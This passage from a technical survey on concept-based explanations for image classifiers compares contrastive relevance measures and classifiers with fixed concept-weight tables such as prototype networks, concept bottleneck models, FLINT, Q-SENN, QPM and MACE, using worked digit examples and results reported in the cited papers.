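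One test of the method used all births in the United States in 2011, with twelve outcomes: survival, the ten leading causes of death, and other causes. Such a model is usually displayed by comparing every class with a base class, here survival. In that display, the curves for all eleven causes of death fell as birthweight rose to 3,000 grams, and a medical expert asked why the risk did not differ more between causes. The standard version showed clear differences, with the risk of dying in an accident lower for the smallest babies and the risk from congenital malformations peaking at 1,500 grams.

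The first display was correct. A very small baby is more likely to die of any given cause, relative to surviving, partly because survival is less likely. So a difference between two classes may describe the model accurately and still mislead a reader who takes it as a statement about one class alone.

This method does not carry over directly to SENN, because a concept's relevance score there depends on the whole image, so the concept has no fixed curve. A simpler option is to subtract each concept's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend this for DeepLIFT, their method for dividing a network's output among its inputs, because adding the same amount to every class's score does not change the softmax output. *Not Just a Black Box*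 (2016), which describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT, applies the same correction to the weights, so that an input with equal weights for all classes gets a contribution of zero.

In the worked example, concept 2 contributes 1.1 on average. Subtracting this leaves −0.1 for the 9, 0.2 for the 4 and −0.1 for the 7, and adding −3 to the scores first would not change these results. A positive result means that the concept contributes more to that class than to the average class. Shrikumar and colleagues instead compare two digits directly. To test DeepLIFT on MNIST, they took images of an 8, ranked the pixels by their score for the 8 minus their score for a 3 or a 6, and erased up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. On 1,000 images, erasing the pixels chosen by the best version of DeepLIFT moved the classifier's output further towards the other digit than erasing those chosen by the rival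 methods.

### Weighing the alternatives

Wang and Wang start from the same observation. In a linear classifier, they point out, one can raise an input's weight by the same amount for every class. This changes the input's contribution to any class, but neither the prediction nor the way the model arrives at it. They compare three ways of removing the common part. Mean contrast subtracts the average contribution to the other classes. Max contrast subtracts the contribution to the strongest other class. Their own proposal, weighted contrast, subtracts a weighted average over the other classes, in which more probable classes count for more:

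$$\phi_i^{t} - \sum_{s \neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi_i^{s}, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{s_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{s_k}}$$

Here $\phi_i^t$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the target class $t$, and $s_s$ is the score of class $s$. In the worked example, the weights are 0.74 for the 4 and 0.26 for the 7, and the results for the 9 are:

| | Contribution to 9 | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
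|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.01 |
| Concept 2 | 1.0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.22 |
| Concept 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Concept 4 | 0.05 | −0.025 | 0 | −0.013 |

Adding a constant to every class changes the first column and none of the others. All three contrasts give concept 2 a negative sign.

The contrast in the mobile-network SENN described earlier is also unaffected by the constant, but it picks the strongest alternative separately for each concept, so the results no longer add up to the lead over any one alternative. For the 9, it would use the 4 as the alternative for concept 2 and the 7 for concept 3.

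Weighted contrast has the advantage of a direct link to the probability. Wang and Wang prove that, for gradient-based methods, it is equivalent to explaining the probability of the class instead of its score, apart from a factor of $p_t(1-p_t)$. Multiplying the weighted contrast by this factor, which is 0.105 for the invented 9, gives an estimate of each concept's effect on the probability of a 9. For concept 2, the estimate is a decrease of about 0.023, and deleting the concept raises the probability by 0.021. The estimate is only accurate for small changes. For concept 1, it is an increase of 0.21, but deleting that concept lowers the probability by 0.46.

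Wang and Wang tested their method on heat maps of pixels, not on named or learned concepts. In one example, a network gave a picture of a seabird a probability of 0.73 for northern fulmar and 0.22 for black-footed albatross. They used GradCAM, a common heat-map method, to find the areas that counted against the albatross, and blurred them. This should have made the albatross more likely, but its probability fell below 0.05. When they instead blurred areas chosen by weighted contrast, the probability rose to 0.84. The ordinary heat maps for the two species were almost the same, because the network relied on the bird's body for both.

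The effect held across five sets of images with many similar classes, such as birds, aircraft and cars. For the bird images, the second most likely species initially had an average of 29 percent of the top two species' combined probability. Blurring everything except the areas in its favour raised this share to 41 percent with ordinary GradCAM and to 78 percent with weighted contrast. Mean contrast produced heat maps almost identical to the ordinary ones because it gives all 199 other species equal weight.

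Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of this work. They had to correct an equation, and learned from Wang and Wang that one experiment had used pixel changes three times as large as the paper stated. They then got similar numbers. In the bird test, the share rose from 29 percent to 46 percent with the ordinary method and to 76 percent with weighted contrast. Their heat maps looked different, with much larger negative areas. They thought the outcome was unsurprising because the tests measure probability and weighted contrast explains probability. They also noted that the original GradCAM paper had mentioned starting from the probability.

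Eriksson and colleagues also tested images that the original experiments left out. Wang and Wang had used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, which would have narrowly excluded the invented 9, with its 4 at 0.09. On the excluded bird images, keeping only the favourable areas gave nearly the same result with both methods, 0.981 and 0.979. When one class dominates, the others are all about equally unlikely, and their heat maps tend to cancel out in the weighted average. Eriksson and colleagues point out that a contrast can still be useful for such images if the dominant class is wrong, since one can compare it directly with the correct class.

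Wang and Wang found that explanations of the class score are better at showing where the object is, while explanations of the probability show what separates the classes. They recommend choosing between the two according to the purpose of the explanation.

### Contrasts between concepts

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) apply the same subtraction to concepts. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and extracted ten concepts for each class they studied. Their extraction method approximates the network's internal activations as sums of a few fixed patterns in non-negative amounts, which avoids the problem of negative activations. They then divide the difference between two class scores among the concepts. If only a linear layer separates the concepts from the class scores, this is the same as subtracting each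 concept's contribution to one class from its contribution to the other, as in the worked example.

One example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which the network often confuses. Concept 9 was important for recognising beagles in general but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. Concept 2 clearly counted in favour of the foxhound, even though it came from images of beagles. The usual ranking of concepts by importance for the beagle did not show this.

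Visser and colleagues tested their rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts. This moved the difference between the class scores further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. It also had more effect than removing the concepts that mattered most for the class overall, especially where the ranking picked out concepts that favoured the other class. They advise against relying on the exact numbers because the extraction loses some information.

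They also split each difference into the concept's effect on the beagle's score and its effect on the other breed's score. For the foxhound, several important concepts raised both scores, which they interpret as shared evidence of a hound or a dog. For the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network seldom confuses with the beagle, more concepts raised only the beagle's score. This might explain why one pair is harder to tell apart than the other, but each effect is a contribution to a single class and so depends on the arbitrary constant. In the worked example, concept 2 looks like shared evidence for the 9 and the 4, with contributions of 1.0 and 1.3. Subtracting 2.3 from each of its scores changes the contributions to −0.15 and 0.15, so the concept seems to oppose the 9 and support the 4. Only the difference between the contributions, −0.3 for the 9 relative to the 4, does not depend on the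 constant.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrastive" in a different sense. There, a contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose removal changes the answer, whatever the new answer is. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that is enough to keep the answer, even if the other concepts are removed. In the worked example, the classifier still answers 9 if only concept 1 or only concept 3 is removed. If both are removed, it answers 4, which scores 1.35, against 1.10 for 7 and 1.05 for 9. Concepts 1 and 3 together are therefore the only contrastive explanation, and each of them alone is an abductive one.

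These explanations depend only on which answer scores highest, so neither rescaling nor adding a constant affects them. They also show that concepts 1 and 3 can substitute for each other, which a list of contributions does not. However, they do not measure how much each concept contributes. The number of possible sets also doubles with each additional concept, so Canizales and colleagues keep the search manageable by assuming that restoring a removed concept never changes the classifier's output from the original answer to a different one.

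### Teapots, vases and the length of an explanation

An explanation can also contrast two images. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), a study from the University of Bamberg, gives the example of a teapot and a vase. Mentioning the spout may be enough to explain why something is a teapot and not a vase, even if it does not fully explain why it is a teapot. The researchers retrained VGG16, an older image network, to tell the two apart, using 622 images of teapots and 636 of vases. For a given teapot, they looked for the vase that the network represented most similarly. They treated 512 units in one of the network's layers as concepts and calculated how much each contributed to the decision on each image. The explanation lists only the concepts that appear for one image but not the other.

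The researchers tested whether stronger concepts lead to shorter explanations. They sorted the concepts by contribution, which they call relevance, and divided the list into four ranges, each with a quarter of the total. The median explanation contained about 17 concepts in the strongest range, 40 in the second, 78 in the third, and 100 in the weakest. The researchers conclude that highly relevant concepts allow simpler explanations.

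Much of this result follows from the definition of the ranges. If each range has to hold a quarter of the total relevance, the weaker ranges need more concepts to reach it, so the lists drawn from them tend to be longer. The medians are therefore weak evidence that strong concepts distinguish the classes better. Even the shortest lists, with about 17 concepts, are a lot for a person to take in, particularly if the concepts have no names.

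The researchers also tested whether altering the images changed the length of the explanations. Turning an image upside down changed the length significantly only in the weakest range, while rotating it by 10 degrees changed it significantly in the other three. Random noise changed the length in all four ranges, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section reports shorter explanations, while the discussion describes longer ones and attributes them to a loss of focus. The researchers did not examine which concepts entered or left the lists, so an explanation could have kept its length while its content changed completely.

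## What changes when each class has fixed concept weights?

If a class weighs each concept in the same way on every image, one table of weights describes the last step of the whole classifier. The class score becomes

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_{ic}\,h_i(x) + b_c$$

where $\theta_{ic}$ no longer depends on the image and $b_c$ is a constant for the class, which some designs leave out. The activations still change from image to image, and so do the contributions. A digit classifier with five concepts then has fifty relevance scores in total, whereas SENN computes fifty new ones for every image.

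Researchers distinguish local explanations of a single decision from global explanations of the classifier's general behaviour. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with logistic regression. The coefficients are the global explanation, and multiplying them by one example's feature values gives the local explanation. A classifier with a fixed table of concept weights provides both. SENN provides only local explanations, because its scores can differ between two images of a 7.

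Fixed weights also make SENN's robustness loss unnecessary, since the relevance scores never change. Norrenbrock therefore describes Q-SENN as a SENN with constant weights, and adds that leaving out this compute-heavy part of training makes larger datasets feasible.

However, an opaque network can do the classification within the concepts, just as it can within SENN's relevance scores. Suppose a classifier has ten concepts, each of which is the score an ordinary network gives to one digit. The table then has a 1 where a concept meets its own digit and a 0 everywhere else. This table is easy to read, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes the digits. Researchers call such concepts class detectors, and several of the designs below include measures against them.

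### Distances to fifteen digits

A year before SENN, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a digit classifier with a fixed table. Its encoder compresses each image into 40 numbers. The network also learns 15 prototypes, which are points in the same 40-dimensional space, and a decoder can display each of them as a picture of a digit. The activation of a concept is the squared distance between the encoded image $z$ and a prototype $p_i$:

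$$h_i(x) = \|z - p_i\|^2$$

A table of 15 by 10 weights turns these distances into class scores. Here are four of its rows, with six of the ten digits:

| Prototype looks like | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25.66 | −0.23 | 1.82 | 1.56 | 3.98 | −1.77 |
| 6 | −5.52 | 2.36 | −11.12 | 2.41 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 2.84 | 1.16 | 4.40 | −0.71 | 0.97 | −18.10 |
| 2 | −1.31 | −2.69 | 2.76 | −4.82 | −4.14 | 4.95 |

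The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for the digit 0. Despite the negative sign, resembling this prototype is strong evidence for a 0, because the activation measures how much the image differs from the prototype. Each unit of squared distance lowers the score for 0 by 25.66. This reduction is small for a handwritten 0, which lies close to the prototype, and large for a 7, which lies far away. For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight belongs to the digit that the prototype resembles.

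One can restore the usual reading by replacing distance with similarity. If similarity is some constant $D$ minus the distance, then

$$\theta_{ic}\,h_i(x) = \theta_{ic}D - \theta_{ic}\,\big(D - h_i(x)\big)$$

The weight on similarity is $-\theta_{ic}$, or +25.66 in the example, and the remaining term is a constant for the class. Subtracting the prototype's average weight over the ten digits only changes $\theta_{ic}$ from −25.66 to −24.93, so the pattern does not come from the arbitrary constant in the previous section either.

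A list of the largest contributions would still be a poor explanation for this network. Small distances make small contributions, so the closest prototype may add or subtract almost nothing. Li and colleagues show a test image of a 6 that is closest to the three prototypes that look like a 6. The network gives the 6 a probability of 99.99 percent, mainly because the image is far from the other digits' prototypes, which lowers those digits' scores.

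The exception is the prototype in the last row of the table, which looks like a 2 but has more negative weights for 7 and 8 than for 2. Li and colleagues suggest that all three digits share this prototype, because it would look like a 7 with its tail covered and like an 8 with two of its ends joined.

The paper also describes a simpler version with one prototype per digit, a weight of −1 for the prototype's own digit and 0 for the others, so the network picks the digit with the nearest prototype. In this version, the weight table adds no information beyond the prototypes. The learned weights are fairly close to these fixed ones.

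The design barely reduced accuracy. It classified 99.22 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.24 percent when an ordinary layer replaced the prototypes and 99.23 percent for a plain convolutional network. Two extra terms in the training objective keep the prototypes realistic. One pulls every prototype towards some training image, and the other pulls every training image towards some prototype. In a test with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images when the researchers removed both terms.

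### Named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) guard against class detectors by defining each concept in advance. Their bird classifier first predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and one linear layer then converts the predictions into scores for 200 species. That layer has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of attribute and species. Some concept bottleneck models have no such weights. For example, their model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays passes ten clinical concepts through a small three-layer network, so no single weight links a concept to the grade.

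*Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways of training. The independent model learns its table from the true attributes, and the sequential model learns it from the predicted attributes. The joint model learns the attributes and the table together, so it can adjust the concepts to suit the classification. On the birds, the error rate was 24.0 percent for the independent model, 24.3 percent for the sequential model and 19.9 percent for the joint model, compared with 17.5 percent for a network without concepts. All three models got only about 3 percent of individual attributes wrong.

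The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers cleaned them by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. The independent model therefore learned its table from at most 200 different lists of attributes, one per species. Its weights reflect which attributes distinguish these lists. An attribute that all birds of a species have can still get a small weight if other attributes already identify the species.

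A user can also correct a concept by hand. If the model has misjudged the wing colour, the user changes that activation, and each species' score changes by its weight for that concept times the correction. Koh and colleagues found in simulations that such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

Newer versions avoid the work of labelling attributes. As *Clarity* (2026) describes, a vision-language model, which places images and text in a common space, can measure how similar an image is to the name of each concept. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies a flaw in many of these versions. If a linear map $V$ turns the image representation $z$ into concept activations, and a table $W$ turns those into class scores, then

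$$s = W(Vz) = (WV)z$$

The two steps merge into a single linear classifier on the image representation, which makes the concepts mathematically redundant. The proposed remedy is to compute the concepts with a small non-linear network, which prevents the merger but does not by itself ensure that an activation represents the concept it is named after.

Another limitation of a learned table is that it only covers the concepts present during training. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) train a second network to produce a concept's weights from a numerical representation of that concept, rather than from the image as SENN does. Users can then replace the whole list of concepts, and the model works well with unseen concepts after one more pass through the training data.

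The model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) still uses a full table, with a weight for every pair of named concept and class, plus a constant for each class. It standardises the activations before multiplying them by the weights, which puts all concepts on a common scale and makes their weights easier to compare. But a standardised activation is negative whenever a concept is weaker than average, so a missing concept with a positive weight counts against the class.

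### FLINT's separate interpreter

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) kept the fixed table but used an ordinary network to make the decision. Its system, FLINT, trains a predictor, which is an unrestricted classifier, together with an interpreter. The interpreter computes a few dozen concept activations from some of the predictor's hidden layers and applies a fixed table to them to predict a class separately.

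Training rewards the interpreter for agreeing with the predictor, keeping enough information to rebuild the image, and using few concepts on any one image but many different concepts across images. Parekh and colleagues include the last condition partly to stop the concepts from becoming a rearranged copy of the class scores.

FLINT calculates what it calls relevance in two steps. It first divides each contribution to the predicted class $\hat c$ by the largest absolute contribution:

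$$r_i(x) = \frac{\theta_{i\hat c}\,h_i(x)}{\max_j |\theta_{j\hat c}\,h_j(x)|}$$

In the invented example of the 9, the contributions 2.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.05 become 1, 0.42, 0.17 and 0.02. A local explanation lists the concepts above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, it lists concepts 1 and 2. For the global explanation, FLINT averages $r_i(x)$ over all training images that it assigns to the class.

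Both steps lose information. After the division, the top concept scores 1 or −1 even if all the evidence was weak. After the averaging, a concept that dominates half of the 7s and is missing from the rest gets the same 0.5 as a concept of moderate importance in every 7. The result also depends on the arbitrary constant. Adding −3 to the relevance of concept 2 for every class, as in the previous section, changes its value from 0.42 to −0.21 without affecting any probability.

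Agreement, which Parekh and colleagues call fidelity, is the percentage of images for which an explanation method gives the same class as the predictor.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: ordinary network | 98.9 | 90.4 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy: SENN | 98.4 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Accuracy: prototype network | 99.2 | 90.0 | – | – |
| Accuracy: FLINT predictor | 98.9 | 90.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
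| Accuracy: FLINT interpreter | 98.3 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Agreement: FLINT interpreter | 98.7 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Agreement: VIBI | 96.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 | 78.6 |
| Agreement: LIME | 95.6 | 67.3 | 31.5 | 76.3 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and QuickDraw contains sketches. The predictor was about as accurate as the same network trained without an interpreter. The interpreter agreed with the predictor more often than VIBI and LIME did, but Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since VIBI and LIME are post-hoc methods that treat the classifier as a black box. Still, the interpreter would explain a different answer from the predictor's on about one CIFAR-10 image in fifteen.

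Parekh and colleagues point out that one could discard the predictor and let the interpreter decide. Every explanation would then be about the model that made the decision. According to the table, accuracy would fall by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and nearly four points on Fashion-MNIST.

FLINT's explanations were much shorter than SENN's on all four datasets, measured by the number of concepts with relevance above various thresholds. At low thresholds, most of SENN's concepts counted as relevant. This does not show that fixed weights make explanations shorter, because FLINT's training directly rewards using few concepts, while SENN's penalty for using many is very weak. The counts also depend on the arbitrary constant.

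FLINT's global explanations are also compact. On CIFAR-10, only 32 of the 360 class-concept pairs had an average relevance above 0.2. Some concepts were relevant to several classes, such as one for cars and trucks that responded mainly to wheels. On MNIST, the digit 1 had one concept for vertical strokes and another for diagonal ones.

### Q-SENN: plus, minus or nothing

Thousands of different decimal weights are hard to take in, even if every concept has a clear meaning. Q-SENN therefore allows each weight only three values: plus, minus or zero. It uses 50 features, and each class has about five non-zero weights. For 200 bird species, about 1,000 of the 10,000 weights are non-zero. The number five comes from psychological research on how many items people can keep in mind at once.

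Norrenbrock begins with an ordinary trained network, selects 50 of its features, and fits a linear layer on them. The next steps simplify this layer:

1. Sort all the weights by absolute size, and find the threshold that leaves five times as many weights as there are classes.
2. Set every weight below the threshold to zero.
3. Calculate the average absolute size $\alpha$ of the remaining weights.
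4. Replace each remaining weight by $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, according to its sign.

For example, if the weights were 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.05 and three had to remain, the threshold would be 0.5 and $\alpha$ would be 0.7. The simplified weights would be 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0.

Norrenbrock then freezes the table and trains the rest of the network further, so that the features adapt to it. The whole cycle runs four times. Without this further training, a sparse table with at most five weights per class, fitted to an ordinary network's features, reached only 77.7 percent accuracy on the birds and 58.0 percent on ImageNet. Q-SENN reached 85.9 and 74.3 percent, compared with 86.7 and 76.1 percent for the ordinary network with a full table.

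The limits also discourage class detectors. With 50 features for 200 species, most features have to serve several species. If two species have a plus for the same feature, a stronger activation raises both scores equally, so it cannot separate them. One measure of reliance on class detectors is the share of a decision that rests on the most important feature. This share averaged 30 percent in Q-SENN and 47 percent in an earlier model with equally few weights but no restriction on their values.

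Q-SENN was also less affected by misleading backgrounds. In a set of altered bird photographs, each species appears against its own type of background in training but a random type in testing. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 39.4 percent, and Q-SENN's to 67.3 percent.

### QPM: five features for every class

In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) still found Q-SENN's table hard to use for comparing classes because some classes have more features than others, some rely on negative weights, and each has its own constant. Their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) removes all three obstacles. Every weight is 0 or 1, every class has exactly five features, and the class score is the sum of those five activations.

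Q-SENN builds its table by rounding. QPM instead treats the choice of features and their assignment to classes as a single optimisation problem. The variable $s_d$ is 1 if the model keeps feature $d$ of the original network, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The aim is to maximise

$$\sum_{c,d} a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d \;-\; \sum_{d,d'} r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'} \;+\; \sum_d \beta_d\,s_d$$

The first term favours features that indicate the class, because $a_{cd}$ is the correlation between the activation of feature $d$ and membership of class $c$. The second term discourages near-duplicates, because $r_{dd'}$ measures how similarly two features relate to the classes. The third term favours features that respond to a small area of the image. The solution must keep 50 features and give each class five of them, and no two classes may have the same five. There are more than two million ways to choose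 five features from 50, far more than the 1,000 required for ImageNet's classes.

Solving the full problem exactly would take too long, so Norrenbrock and colleagues first solve it without some of the constraints and then add those that the solution violates. This takes a few hours for birds or cars and about eleven hours for ImageNet, and the result is within 1 percent of the best possible value. They then freeze the table and train the network further, as in Q-SENN.

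On ImageNet, QPM gave Rottweilers and Dobermanns four shared features and one separate feature each, which responded to the head. The table therefore implies that the model will confuse the two breeds when the head isn't clearly visible, and the researchers show photographs in which this happens. A practical advantage of a global explanation is that a user can anticipate such a mistake before seeing the image.

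Restricting the weights to 0 and 1 also removes most of the freedom to rewrite them that the previous section described. Multiplying a feature's weights by ten, or adding a constant to them for every class, would produce values other than 0 and 1. But this restriction is the designers' convention, and the probabilities still depend only on differences between classes.

### CHiQPM: classes that differ in one feature

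In QPM, pairs of classes that differ in only one feature are rare. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, add a constraint that forces the most similar classes to share all but one of their features. At the standard setting, each class is paired this way with one other class on average. CHiQPM also sets negative activations to zero, so a missing feature neither raises nor lowers a score.

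The new constraint creates a problem for training. When two classes that differ in only one feature get similar scores, strengthening a feature they share raises both scores and hardly improves the prediction. Training therefore acts almost entirely on the feature that differs. In the researchers' small worked example, the training signal was about 4,000 times as strong for this feature as for the shared ones. The feature might then learn to respond to anything typical of its class, which would turn it back into a class detector. To prevent this, CHiQPM adds a training term that rewards all five features of the correct class equally and penalises activity in the other 45.

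The CHiQPM paper gives these accuracies, in percent:

| | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, full table | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

Q-SENN's figure for the birds is lower here than in its own paper because the researchers used smaller, cropped images.

CHiQPM also gives a more detailed local explanation, which orders the predicted class's features by activation and shows which other classes share the strongest ones. For a photograph of a bronzed cowbird with a pale eye, a version with three features per class detected two that several black birds share, but the third, a red eye, was barely active. The model can then predict the whole group of black birds instead of guessing one species.

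Norrenbrock and colleagues use held-out images to decide how large such groups must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. When that rate was 88 percent on the birds, the groups contained 1.22 species on average, close to the 1.16 of a standard method that gives no explanation. At 95 percent, they contained 9.05 species, compared with 2.41 for the standard method. The researchers found that CHiQPM's groups were more coherent, meaning that their members shared more of the attributes that people had recorded, but at 95 percent the user has to consider nearly four times as many species.

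*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) attaches the same kind of binary table to DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images without labels. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains only a small network between DINOv2 and the table. This model reached 88.3 percent accuracy on birds and 94.0 percent on cars, compared with 87.9 and 91.7 percent for a linear layer with 768 weights per class. A version with 40 features and four per class did just as well. The comparison somewhat favors the binary table, because the linear layer had no small network in front of it and its accuracy was lower than in DINOv2's original evaluation.

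### Evidence that belongs to one class

SIC takes the opposite approach to sharing. It selects several training images of each class, called support images, and measures how similar a new image is to each of them. With $v_i^c$ for the representation of support image $i$ of class $c$, the class score is

$$s_c(x) = b + \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), v_i^c\big)$$

where $f(x)$ represents the new image, and $b$ and $T$ are constants that are the same for all classes. If each similarity counts as a concept, it has a weight of $1/T$ for the class that owns it and 0 for all others. The table itself is uninformative, much like that of a classifier made of class detectors. What explains the decision is the set of support images, together with heat maps of the areas that made them similar to the new image.

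These heat maps can reveal faults. For one support image of the class "TV/monitor", the map highlighted the keyboard as well as the screen, and Wolf and colleagues concluded that the model had learned a bias from the data. But unlike QPM, SIC can't identify a feature that two dog breeds share. The number of support images also grows with the number of classes. At three per class, 120 breeds would need 360.

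SIC avoids the problem of the arbitrary constant. It is trained on each class as a separate yes-or-no question, without softmax, so adding the same amount to every class score would change the probabilities. A contribution to one class can therefore be interpreted without comparing it with other classes. Compared with ordinary networks, SIC was slightly more accurate on everyday photographs with several labels, 0.65 percentage points less accurate on chest X-rays, and 3.7 points less accurate on dog breeds.

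### What a fixed table gives up

With fixed weights, a concept's importance cannot depend on what else is in the image. A short horizontal bar might suggest a 7 when it crosses a long diagonal stroke, and a 4 when it crosses a vertical one. SENN can give the bar a different weight in each case. A classifier with a fixed table must either have a separate concept for "bar across a diagonal" or ignore the combination.

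The accuracy figures suggest that fixing each class's concept weights does little harm to accuracy. FLINT's interpreter, which has fixed weights, was about as accurate as SENN on MNIST and QuickDraw and more accurate on the other two datasets, although it also used the predictor's hidden layers. In SENN, most of the complexity lies in the network that computes the relevance scores. With fixed weights, all of it lies in the concepts, so a reader who understands every weight may still not know what the concepts respond to.

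Limiting the weights to three values sacrifices little accuracy. With this limit, Norrenbrock's model scored 85.9 percent on birds and 92.9 percent on cars, compared with 85.4 and 92.6 percent without it. The unrestricted model did better only on the birds with misleading backgrounds, at 70.0 percent compared with 67.3. Allowing more than three values did not generally help either. The local explanation still shows differences in strength, since one feature can be more active than another. But the global table no longer shows whether a red eye matters more to a species than a black wing.

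Negative weights also seem unnecessary for accuracy, since QPM came within 0.1 percentage points of Q-SENN on ImageNet without them. But they allow a kind of explanation that a binary table cannot give directly. In an example from Norrenbrock, a breed of dog might have a negative weight for a catlike feature. In a binary table, the same feature could only count in favour of the cats. The dog's score would still fall relative to theirs, but the dog's row would not show why.

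## How is class relevance estimated for a classifier already trained?

Most image classifiers have no concept layer, so they have no relevance scores to read off. A post-hoc method has to supply both a set of concepts and a number for how much each concept matters to each class. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the two steps that all such methods share. The number may measure how much the concept added to the class score, how the score would change with slightly more of the concept, or how much accuracy depends on the concept. The same concept can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

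### A small layer that copies the probability

*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) attaches a few small networks to a trained classifier and trains them to reproduce its predictions from concepts. The classifier does not change. Their input is the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, which has several hundred channels, one per filter.

MACE gives every class its own concepts and processes each in three steps:

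1. It computes a weighted sum of the channels at every position and sets negative results to zero. The result is a map of where the concept appears, which can be enlarged and laid over the image.
2. A small network turns the map into an embedding, a list of 32 numbers. Training pulls together the embeddings of one concept from different images and pushes apart those of different concepts. An ear should therefore get similar numbers wherever it appears.
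3. A final layer multiplies the embedding by a list of weights, which gives the concept's relevance for the class.

With $e_{jk}(x)$ for the embedding of concept $j$ of class $k$, and $w_{jk}$ for its weights, the last step is

$$r_{jk}(x) = w_{jk}\cdot e_{jk}(x), \qquad \hat p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j r_{jk}(x)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights until $\hat p_k$ is close to the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. (The formulas printed in the paper have an extra factor in $r_{jk}$ and leave out half of the training loss. Both look like misprints, since they conflict with the description in words.)

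Relevance in MACE is a contribution, because it already includes the activation. The contributions add up to the log-odds of the class against all the others together, $\ln\big(p_k/(1-p_k)\big)$, so a contribution of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the invented example of the 9, the class score is 3.85 and the log-odds are 2.0. Adding a constant to every class score would change the class score but not the log-odds, so MACE avoids the problem of the arbitrary constant.

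The attachment also has to rebuild the classifier's next layer from all the embeddings, and training penalises any change in the classifier's output when it continues from the rebuilt layer. This ensures that the embeddings contain the information the classifier needs. It doesn't constrain the contributions, which only have to add up to the right total, so the classifier may have reached the same probability in a different way.

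Kumar and colleagues tested MACE on a VGG16 network that recognised ten kinds of animal with 92.7 percent accuracy, and trained ten concepts for each animal. They discarded a concept if most of the images with its highest contributions showed other animals, if its contribution was positive on more than half of all test images, or if it covered nearly the whole picture. On photographs of places, only two or three concepts per class remained.

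To test whether the classifier used the concepts, they removed the corresponding regions from the images. Removing a single concept, such as an animal's ear, hardly changed the probabilities, which they explain by the classifier compensating with the other concepts. Compensation would be a problem for any additive explanation, because deleting a term from a sum always changes the total by that term. But a probability close to 1 can hardly change even without compensation. If the log-odds drop from 7 to 5, the probability only falls from 0.999 to 0.993, so the test cannot show whether the classifier compensated or was simply very confident.

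They then removed the regions of all the concepts together. This lowered the probability of the predicted class more than removing the regions marked by GradCAM, other heat-map methods, or randomly combined channels. But they compared the methods at equal thresholds rather than equal areas, and the combined regions of several concepts may cover more of the image than one heat map. The test also doesn't use the contributions, so it shows at most that MACE finds important regions, not that MACE ranks them correctly.

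MACE can explain why a class other than the predicted one received some probability. For a picture of a fox, the classifier also gave some probability to German shepherd and wolf. The other methods produced the same heat map for both classes, while MACE highlighted smaller parts, such as the ears and legs, that differed between the classes. In a picture of a wolf, the second most likely class was fox, and only one fox concept, the legs, contributed positively. In most images, the background contributed very strongly to the predicted class, so the classifier seems to have relied heavily on the animals' surroundings.

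Kumar and colleagues also found that the concepts of the correct class had higher average contributions than the concepts of other classes. This result weakly supports the estimated contributions, because training fits their totals to the class probabilities, and the discarding rules removed many concepts that did not follow this pattern.

### Sensitivity to a concept

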